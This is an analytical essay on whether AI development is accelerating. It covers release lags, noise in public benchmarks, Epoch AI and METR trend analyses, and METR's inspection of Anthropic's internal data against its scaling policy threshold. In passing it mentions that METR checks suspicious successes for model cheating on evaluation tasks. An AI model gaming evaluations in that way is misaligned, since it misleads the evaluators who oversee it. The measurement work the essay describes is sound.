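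Gains in speed are easy to miss in a list of scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A capability index would reflect the seven-point rise but not the time saved.

Most people also have no use for the skills that improve fastest. Lovely (2025) pointed this out in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, when many news stories described AI as slowing down. In June 2023, the best model barely beat chance on a set of very hard science questions, and by September 2024 OpenAI's o1 outscored human experts. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% to about 72% in roughly a year. Someone who used a chatbot to write emails would have noticed little of this. But Lovely's evidence came from public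 benchmarks, so people who followed the scores could see these gains.

### Unreleased models seen through their results

Sometimes the public learns of an unreleased model from something it has produced. On 8 September 2026, five days after Astra's launch, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. About 10,000 agents working at once produced the proof, running on what OpenAI called a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

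Anthropic's unreleased work became visible in a similar way on 5 October, when Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*. 3SUM is the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. An internal Anthropic model proved that the time can grow slightly more slowly, with the length raised to the power 1.9992, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof.

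A published result sets a minimum for the release lag, because the model must have existed before the result did. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If an early version solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the lag was at least nine weeks. The timing allows this but does not prove it. Traces in software reveal a model much closer to its release. EconoTimes' *Codex Usage Records Surface ‘gpt-6.2-astra’ Identifier* (2026) reported the model's name on 6 November, days before the release.

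Such glimpses are a poor guide to how much better the unreleased model is. Developers publish the problems their models solve but seldom the ones they fail on, and few customers could afford to run 10,000 agents on one question. A released model with the same resources might or might not have come close to the same result. Nobody outside the developer can run that comparison or place the unreleased model on a public index.

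### Whether release lags are growing

Competition gives developers a strong reason to keep the lag between internal use and public release short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1 two days before Astra and 12 weeks after Fable 5. At that rate, a company that kept each new model to itself for six months would be selling one about two versions behind its best. Launches this frequent will sometimes coincide by chance, so the timing does not prove that any company hurried.

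The documented lags do not appear to be growing. GPT-4's lag was at most about seven months, the Mythos class took 15 weeks to reach the public, and Astra took weeks. But only Mythos Preview has an exact starting date, so a trend would be hard to detect. These cases also leave out models that a developer does not intend to sell, such as the internal-only model in Anthropic's August risk report, which scored slightly above Mythos 5.

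Even if the delay before release stays the same, faster progress widens the gap between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. Suppose a developer's models gain 12 points a year on some index and reach the public after three months. The best internal model is then 3 points ahead of the best public one. If the pace doubles, the lead grows to 6 points.

To hide the doubling in its internal progress, the developer would have to limit the yearly gain in public scores to what it now achieves internally in six months. The lag between internal use and public release would then grow by six months every year, so a three-month lag would become nine months after one year and fifteen after two. The Mythos class reached the public in less than half that time, and Astra did so even sooner.

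## Public benchmark trends: what they can detect, and how late

With a release lag of a few months, a lasting speed-up in a developer's internal research should reach public benchmarks within a year. Outsiders would need longer to recognise it, because new flagship models arrive only every few months and every score has a margin of error, which makes the start of a faster trend look much like ordinary scatter.

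### Delay and noise in a worked example

A hypothetical developer's models gain 15 points a year on a capability index and reach the public four months after staff first use them. Its progress then speeds up to 29 points a year. Six months later, its best internal model is 7 points above the old trend, because the developer has been gaining an extra 14 points a year for half a year. Its best public model is only 2.3 points above the old trend, because staff first used that model four months earlier, when the faster pace was only two months old.

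A gap of 2.3 points is too small to stand out from the error in the scores. Epoch AI scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9 on its index, with an error range from 146.6 to 152.6, or about 3 points either way. Most of the other leading models from the last two months of 2025 had ranges at least as wide.

The table covers one year at the invented developer. It compares internal models with the old internal trend and public models with the old public trend.

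| Months since the speed-up | Internal points above old trend | Public points above old trend | Internal lead over public, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 0 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 2.3 | 9.7 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| 12 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 9.7 |

From the fourth month, public scores also rise by 29 points a year, so a constant lag only delays the new slope. By the ninth month, public models score almost 6 points above the old trend, which is about twice the usual margin of error. Outsiders should begin to notice then, unless the developer has kept lengthening the lag.

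The internal lead has meanwhile grown from 5 points to almost 10. An outsider who added the usual 5 points to the best public score would underestimate the developer's best model by nearly 5 points.

Outsiders need even longer to measure the size of the speed-up. At the new pace, two flagships released three months apart should differ by about 7 points. If each score can be wrong by 3 points in either direction, the measured rate of progress could be anywhere from 5 to 53 points a year. If the models are released a year apart, the range narrows to between 23 and 35. An outsider might therefore suspect a speed-up after nine months, but would need about 16 months to rule out an increase of only 50%.

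### Why public scores are so noisy

A single developer provides few useful data points. Anthropic beat its own best score on Epoch AI's index five times in 2025, and three of the five gains were smaller than 3 points. An analyst can get more data by combining several developers' scores, but a speed-up at one developer may then not show in the combined trend.

Some of the most informative models are also missing. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, the company's own chart showed the model ahead of rival products but behind Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Outsiders who wanted to plot Mythos Preview had to rely on results from Anthropic or the few organisations with access.

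Scores also depend on how much computing time a model uses on each task. Epoch AI's figures are for particular settings, such as GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" effort level. OpenAI's o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computing time per answer, scored 2 points higher than o3. At 15 points a year, that is about seven weeks of progress. A trend can therefore steepen when developers and testers use more computing time on each answer, even if the underlying models improve no faster.

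A change in the tests can have a similar effect. In January 2026, METR revised the tasks behind its measure of time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and removed or rewrote many of the old ones (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one early version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, so progress looked about a quarter faster although the models had not changed. METR considers the new set better, and the new doubling time is within the old margin of error.

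METR also changed the software that gives models their tools and manages each attempt. On the same tasks, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Most of the differences between the old and new software could be due to chance, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. Changing the software can shift an estimate by as much as the difference between successive models.

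Benchmarks also give imprecise estimates when they are too easy for the model. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the interval was so wide because the model could do almost everything in the test, so its score depended on a few very long tasks. If time horizons double every four months, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take more than 14 months.

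Testing adds further delay to the release lag. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation takes one to two weeks or more. METR runs each task six times, often has to restart runs that break, and has people check suspicious successes for cheating. It published its estimate for Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced the model. At that point it had no estimates for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it does not promise to test every important model.

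Many of these errors matter less for trends than for individual scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A consistent error in the human times could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the slope. The analysis did not test whether METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. If METR did, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong.

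Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's estimates jumped from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, and part of that rise may come from this unevenness in the scale.

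### The speed-up of 2024

Analysts have detected one large acceleration in public scores, which Epoch AI dates to April 2024. It was 90%, about as large as the one in the worked example. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's data ran to December 2025, 20 months after the acceleration it identified.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined the question more closely, using Epoch's capability index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each. The simplest was a single straight line. Others bent once or steepened continuously, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

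Almost any flexible curve can fit past scores, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the scores of the early models only and measured how well the curve predicted the scores of models released in the next six months. It then added one more model to the early group and repeated the test. It also checked that more frequent releases had not created a false impression of faster progress.

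Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on every measure except WeirdML. Two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer in the same months, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

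Several steepening curves predicted the scores about as well as the two straight lines did, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Two straight lines would mean that a new method sped up progress once and the pace then held steady. If AI were speeding up its own development, with each model helping to build the next one sooner, the curve would keep steepening. Two years after the break, public data could show that progress had sped up but not whether it was still speeding up.

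The WeirdML index had risen along a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change in slope. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

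### Mythos Preview: a new trend or a single jump?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it reported that its models had begun to improve faster on the AECI, its internal version of the capability index. Anthropic had split the scores at an earlier model, fitted a straight line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's results for two different split points.

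| Model at the break | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slopes are almost the same because both come from years of older models. The later ones differ so much because Opus 4.6 came out only two months before the announcement of Mythos Preview, and the slope from that point depends mostly on a single new score. A 3-point error in that score would change the slope from Opus 4.6 by 18 points a year and the slope from Opus 4.5 by 8. An error of that size is quite possible. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain.

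The two ratios imply very different rates of future progress. With a ratio of 1.86, Anthropic's models would be improving at about the faster pace in the worked example. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers a more extreme speed-up, in which time horizons double every month from then on. By the end of 2026, models would complete tasks that take a person more than five working years. The article calls this unlikely and considers Mythos Preview more likely to be an outlier. Anthropic said it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

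Outside estimates made the jump look much less remarkable. Epoch AI had not scored the model, so Naam converted the model's AECI score to the public scale. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the result at about 161, on the public trend that began in 2024. The figure may be slightly too high, because Anthropic appears to have set the scale with the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That mistake would stretch the scale, exaggerating gains in points but leaving the ratio between two slopes unchanged.

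A reader of *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* pointed out that both charts rest on the same AECI scores, so this was not an independent test of the model. The conversion only let Mythos Preview be compared with models from OpenAI and Google. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also suspects mistakes in the conversion, since its score for the older Claude 3 Opus does not match the public one.

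A model can be far above its own developer's trend and still be on the trend for the whole field. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest public score, 154, and Anthropic's best model had 150. If Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 161, the company's best score rose 11 points in about four and a half months, or 30 points a year, while the best score by any developer rose 7 points, or about 18 a year. On this reading, much of the jump was Anthropic catching up with Google and overtaking it. That could still reflect faster research at Anthropic, but the trend in the field's best score would barely show it.

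The two indexes may also measure somewhat different skills. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* guesses that Anthropic's benchmarks include more coding and agent tasks, while hard mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch AI's index. A model with unusually large gains in coding would then do better on the AECI. Mythos Preview's gains were uneven. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a major advance when it combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

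Opus 4.7 was the first check on whether Anthropic's trend had changed. Anthropic calculated that it scored about 1 point above the old AECI line, which is within the normal error, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. The old line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

Zvi concluded that Mythos Preview was above the line because it was a larger model. It cost about five times as much to use as the Opus models, which suggests it was several times their size. If size explains the jump, Anthropic made it without improving its methods any faster and could repeat it only by increasing size again. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* expresses less confidence that Anthropic used an exceptional amount of training compute. One outside guess of the amount is close to what the industry's long-run trend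 would predict, though it could still have been high for Anthropic.

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers a fluke or an unusually large training run the most plausible explanations for the apparent acceleration. In either case, later models should fall back towards the old slope. If models were instead acquiring general skills for long tasks, or AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, progress should have stayed fast.

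The result for Opus 4.7 fits the first two explanations better, but it is little evidence of how much Mythos Preview would help later research. Anthropic's staff had little time to use Mythos Preview to improve Opus 4.7, because they first received it in late February and the two models were announced only nine days apart. A low score for Opus 4.7 also could not change Anthropic's slope ratio, because the company counts only models that beat its previous best. A ratio calculated this way reflects a jump immediately but is unaffected by an ordinary model that follows it.

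Scores from later models suggest more than a single jump. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times faster than before since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). That is close to the lower of Anthropic's two original ratios. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the scores well. On that account, a larger model and faster research both contributed.

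Customers who tested only the models they could buy would have seen none of this in April, when Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the old trend line. They first got a Mythos-class model in June, and by then the line had risen by more than 2 points. A model that only matched Mythos Preview would then have been about 3.5 points above the line, little more than the margin of error.

### Why abilities relevant to AI research are hard to measure

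METR's tests for Mythos Preview could not settle the dispute because they could reliably measure time horizons only up to 16 hours, while forecasts based on the model's AECI score ranged from about 40 to 87 hours. METR needed harder tasks, and on 20 November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published results for public models on a new set.

The new set has tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

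In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design a new test of AI capabilities. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

A change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is real progress, but it cannot be used to calculate a doubling time. Nobody knows how much a model must improve to move from one rating to the next, and the ratings depend on a few expert readers. If the pace of improvement doubled, METR might see models reach the next rating sooner, but it would struggle to distinguish this from the effects of a generous reader or an easier assignment. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard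 to establish.

Outsiders would learn most about AI's effect on research from how well models make research judgements, such as which experiment to run or which direction to pursue. Designing a good test is part of AI research and calls for the same kind of judgement. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to the choice of a research direction than to tasks with checkable answers, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong. Public scores on checkable tasks could therefore rise quickly while models remain poor at the decisions that limit research. An improvement in those decisions could also go unnoticed, because few public benchmarks test them.

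Very long tasks are also hard to time, even when a computer can check the result, because a person has to do each one. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. People also fail at long tasks, and METR's usual method averages only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures would raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

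Timing people on longer tasks costs more. If METR paid three specialists $100 an hour to attempt a task that takes four working weeks, it would spend $48,000. Twenty such tasks would cost almost $1 million before METR had tested any model. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, cost about $100,000 to make.

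Such tests also take time to build. If the best models can do half of all 40-hour tasks now and the doubling time is four months, the best models eight months from now will be able to do half of all 160-hour tasks. An organisation that spent those eight months writing 160-hour tasks and timing people on them would finish just as the best models began to pass half of them. If a speed-up halved the doubling time, models would reach that level in four months, before the tests that could have measured the speed-up were ready.

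## METR's inspection of Anthropic: internal data set against the public record

Outsiders who rely on public scores have to wait for new releases, and even when the trend clearly changes, they can't tell from the scores what caused it. Someone inside a developer can see how unreleased models score and how the company's compute, staff and use of AI have changed. METR had this kind of access when it inspected Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its study is the most direct published test of whether faster research has made a developer's models improve faster.

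### What METR could see

METR set out to determine whether the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It worked on this for about eleven weeks with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcount and AI use, and its forecasts for a future model.

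For each unreleased model, METR also had the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. Outsiders can date a model only by its release, so they cannot place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for access and redact any non-public information from the published report. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore relied on Anthropic's records and on what staff said.

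Midway through the inspection, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. The check could have shown how much of Anthropic's research goes into work that would not raise a capability score.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's possible conflicts of interest. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

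### How much faster the models improved

Most of METR's team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

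The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, the past year brought about 13 months of progress at the old pace, a difference outsiders would hardly notice, while at 2.9 it brought almost three years.

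The assumption matters because Anthropic's best models can now do most of the tasks in its benchmarks. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 in the index formula, a rise from 50% to 90% is worth about 22 points of capability, and a rise from 90% to 98% is worth another 17. If the difficulty of the tasks followed a bell curve instead, the first rise would still be worth about 22 points, but the second only about 13. The choice of curve therefore most affects the newest models, which score closest to the top and determine the index's recent slope.

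When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this result among the assessment's important limitations. Adding other companies' scores changes the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks, which can change the distance between two Claude models.

METR offers two readings of the lower figure. One is that Anthropic's figures understate how fast its models improved before October 2025, in which case much of the apparent acceleration would come from an error in the baseline. If the models now gain 29 points a year and used to gain 21, rather than the 15 implied by Anthropic's figures, their rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.4 rather than 1.9.

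Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. When rivals train for a benchmark, their high scores make it look easier than it is, and a Claude model gets too little credit for doing well on it. The estimate of 1.9 would then be closer to the truth. However, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the opposite suspicion in the spring, that Anthropic might optimise its models for its own internal benchmarks and so inflate their AECI scores. Testing every developer's models on unseen tasks would help to settle this, because the most heavily tuned models should drop furthest from their old scores.

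The ratio could be exaggerated even if the scores are accurate, because Anthropic improved its models relatively slowly for a time before late 2025, and a return to an ordinary pace would look like an acceleration. METR also gives reasons the true figure could be higher, including the possibility that Anthropic is closer to automating research than the scores suggest.

### What the unreleased models added

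Unreleased models raised the estimate only slightly. Mowshowitz compares METR's figure of about 1.9 with an earlier figure of about 1.7 from Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, and attributes the increase to the additional internal models. If Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year, the two ratios imply gains of 28.5 and 25.5 points a year. The 3-point difference is about the usual error in one model's score.

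nostalgebraist sees an acceleration of about the same size without using any of Anthropic's internal data. On Epoch AI's public index, the slope for Anthropic's best models roughly doubled in late 2025, although the public scores are sparse and noisy. If Anthropic had been keeping most of its acceleration inside the company, its internal scores should have sped up much more than its public ones. They did not, so unreleased models explain little of the difference between an eightfold rise in code and a twofold rise in the pace of improvement.

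The internal models matter more for deciding whether progress jumped once or began a faster trend. In the spring of 2026, analysts could not tell which of these Claude Mythos Preview represented. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by the old pace, but that the newer internal models rule this out.

A single jump and a steeper slope would produce similar scores at first and very different ones later. Suppose Anthropic's models had been gaining 15 points a year. The table shows how far above this old trend its best model would be in three cases: Mythos Preview was a one-time jump of 6 points in February 2026, the pace rose to 29 points a year in October 2025, or a 6-point jump came with a rise in the pace to 1.63 times the old one.

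| Date | One-time jump | Faster pace | Jump and smaller rise in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| June 2026 | 6.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| October 2026 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| October 2027 | 6.0 | 28.0 | 21.8 |

The three predictions for February differ by no more than the usual error. By October 2026, a model that matched either of the faster trends would be at least 6 points above the level expected after a one-time jump. Several such models would be strong evidence against a jump alone. But Brinsa reports the conclusion more cautiously than Mowshowitz does, saying that the newer models made a lasting change look more plausible.

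The last column shows the combination that dprkay fitted to METR's data. Its predictions are so close to those of a faster pace alone that the scores up to October 2026 are not enough to tell them apart. The difference matters for the future, however, because the jump adds to progress only once. In the table, the two predictions are less than 2 points apart in October 2026 but more than 6 points apart a year later.

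dprkay also allowed for a delay before Mythos Preview could affect later models, since training takes time and researchers need to learn how to use a new model well. With a ten-week delay, the later slope came out at 1.69 times the old one. dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before during much of 2026 and reached about twice the old pace only recently. If so, METR's conclusion about October is right, but the pace was still increasing.

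METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, even though a jump would normally suggest that Anthropic had used much more computing power to train Mythos Preview. To reconcile the two, dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have used about as much compute as the long-run trend predicted, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less. Customers would then have seen two models weaker than the trend, followed by a sudden catch-up when Anthropic released a larger model.

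Smaller models may also benefit later from Anthropic's largest ones. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent slope was 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The smaller models cannot keep gaining faster for long without overtaking the larger ones. dprkay thinks Anthropic may be using Mythos outputs to train its Opus models, a form of distillation, though this seems only a partial explanation. If Anthropic is doing this, Opus customers are still receiving gains that it first made in a larger model.

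The internal scores also suggest how far ahead Anthropic's unreleased models are. Two of them, labelled Model 2 and Model 3 Early, have the same dates on METR's chart as public models but score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay takes each pair to be different versions of the same underlying model. At 29 points a year, the gap equals about three weeks of progress. At that pace, a four-month release lag would put the best internal model almost 10 points ahead.

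Comparing models with the same date leaves out the weeks before a release, when staff may be using a model that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's lead would be larger in those weeks. Still, neither of these two unreleased models was much better than the one customers could buy, so Anthropic did not hide a large advance by keeping them internal.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. A ratio of 1.9 means that progress has sped up by 0.9 times the old rate. 80% of that increase is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure from METR's estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

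That was far more than most forecasters had expected. A forecasting model by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7 times by November 2026, even with the assumptions of the team member who expected the fastest progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A result this surprising is a reason both to revise the forecasts and to check the estimate carefully. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts sharply, and say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source.

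METR can be more certain about some causes than others. It had Anthropic's figures for training compute, so it could check whether that compute had begun to grow faster. But Tadepalli's argument that AI caused less than half of the acceleration depends on growth in the compute available for research experiments, which is a separate input. A steady trend in training compute would not rule that argument out.

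METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. This makes the attribution harder to check, because the public scores could follow the same straight line before and after AI became the main cause. If AI had caused the whole acceleration, analysts could compare the date of the trend break with the date when useful agents arrived.

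Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much was due to AI. METR quotes 11 researchers, and dprkay notes that two of them mentioned hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other ranked it in the top two. Another researcher favoured a different non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. Hiring increases research labour without increasing labour uplift, so if Anthropic had doubled its research staff faster than in earlier years, its models could have improved faster even with no help from AI.

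Some of the interviews show how AI could have helped. One researcher said that writing the code for an idea used to take a day or two, which put people off some experiments, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. This would increase the number of experiments if Anthropic had enough compute to run them. But the account does not show how many of the extra ideas worked, or whether people had been right to skip such ideas before.

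The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from informal Slack polls, where they voted by emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The figure is the average answer, and METR considers it very loose evidence. Cotra's inference from METR's finding implies a similar labour uplift, but the polls can't confirm it, because people choosing an emoji probably haven't worked out what their whole job would be like without AI.

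METR says AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". The 80% estimate therefore refers mainly to people getting more done with AI. If models begin to make such contributions, the current relationship between staff productivity and model progress may no longer hold.

### Whether reinforcement learning explains the change

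nostalgebraist proposes another cause. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024, when OpenAI's did after the introduction of reasoning models. Their own change in late 2025 looks much the same, with a fairly straight line before and after it. Anthropic may simply have begun to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

Epoch AI's data fit the first part of this argument. After September 2024, the top score on its public index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. OpenAI made four of the first five reasoning models to set a new record, starting with o1-mini, so the field's acceleration in 2024 came largely from OpenAI.

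If agents had doubled progress across the industry in 2025, on top of the doubling in 2024, the best public scores would now be rising about four times as fast as they were before the first doubling. nostalgebraist finds no sign of this. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic then caught up with OpenAI because its pace had been slightly higher both before and after its own speedup. Agents were too weak to explain the 2024 acceleration, so it seems odd to need them to explain such a similar one a year later.

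The tasks involved are also consistent with reinforcement learning as an explanation. METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, and the 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found was mostly in programming and mathematics. But AI would also help researchers most with work they can check easily, so both explanations predict faster progress on the same benchmarks.

METR, like nostalgebraist, thinks that non-AI factors were important in late 2025, but the two differ over why the pace stayed high in 2026. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, emphasises this difference, arguing that the acceleration may have begun for several reasons but that AI is probably the main reason it has continued.

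OpenAI's history weakens the argument that AI is driving Anthropic's faster progress simply because that progress has lasted. OpenAI's own faster pace lasted well into 2025, when agents still contributed little to research, so a change in training methods can keep progress at twice the old rate for more than a year. To credit AI at Anthropic, one would have to show that the effect of reinforcement learning was wearing off and that AI was now sustaining the pace instead. METR may have been able to show this, because it saw internal metrics on reinforcement learning and the training compute in each area, but its reasons for attributing the current pace to AI are redacted.

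Later scores could help separate the two explanations. If reinforcement learning caused a single change, Anthropic's models should continue along the new straight line, or slow down if the method runs into limits. If better models are increasingly speeding up research, the line should get steeper. dprkay's guess of a rise from 1.5 to 2 during 2026 would support the second explanation, but dprkay also warns that the apparent pattern may be noise. A capability index may also tend to produce straight lines, because test makers write harder benchmarks when models improve and developers train for existing benchmarks.

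Evidence from other companies also supports METR's explanation less well. OpenAI's experiments per researcher had almost levelled off by the autumn, and Google DeepMind's internal index rose steadily. This may be because Anthropic is far ahead, an objection that Naam discusses in his article about the other two companies. Anthropic has not released the comparable data that could test this.

### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

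METR found that Anthropic had measured much of the acceleration before outsiders heard of it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

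METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The latter fits 1.2 as well as 1.97, and a reader of the public version could not tell which was closer to Anthropic's view. Chan and Huamani quote METR's broader verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

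This matters because a factor of 2 appears in one of Anthropic's own safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle risks from increasingly capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if two things are true:

- It observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
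- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's models had gained an average of 15 points a year over that period but 18 during their best sustained stretch, a current pace of 29 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the faster rate.

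The wording about causes makes the threshold easier to meet. According to Cotra's summary, the overall pace has to double, but AI only has to be a plausible reason for it. METR's estimate of 80% would probably satisfy the condition about AI's role. If AI had to double the pace by itself, the AI-driven acceleration of about 1.7 would fall short. Anthropic can also meet the condition about overall pace through its own forecasts, before its measured progress has doubled.

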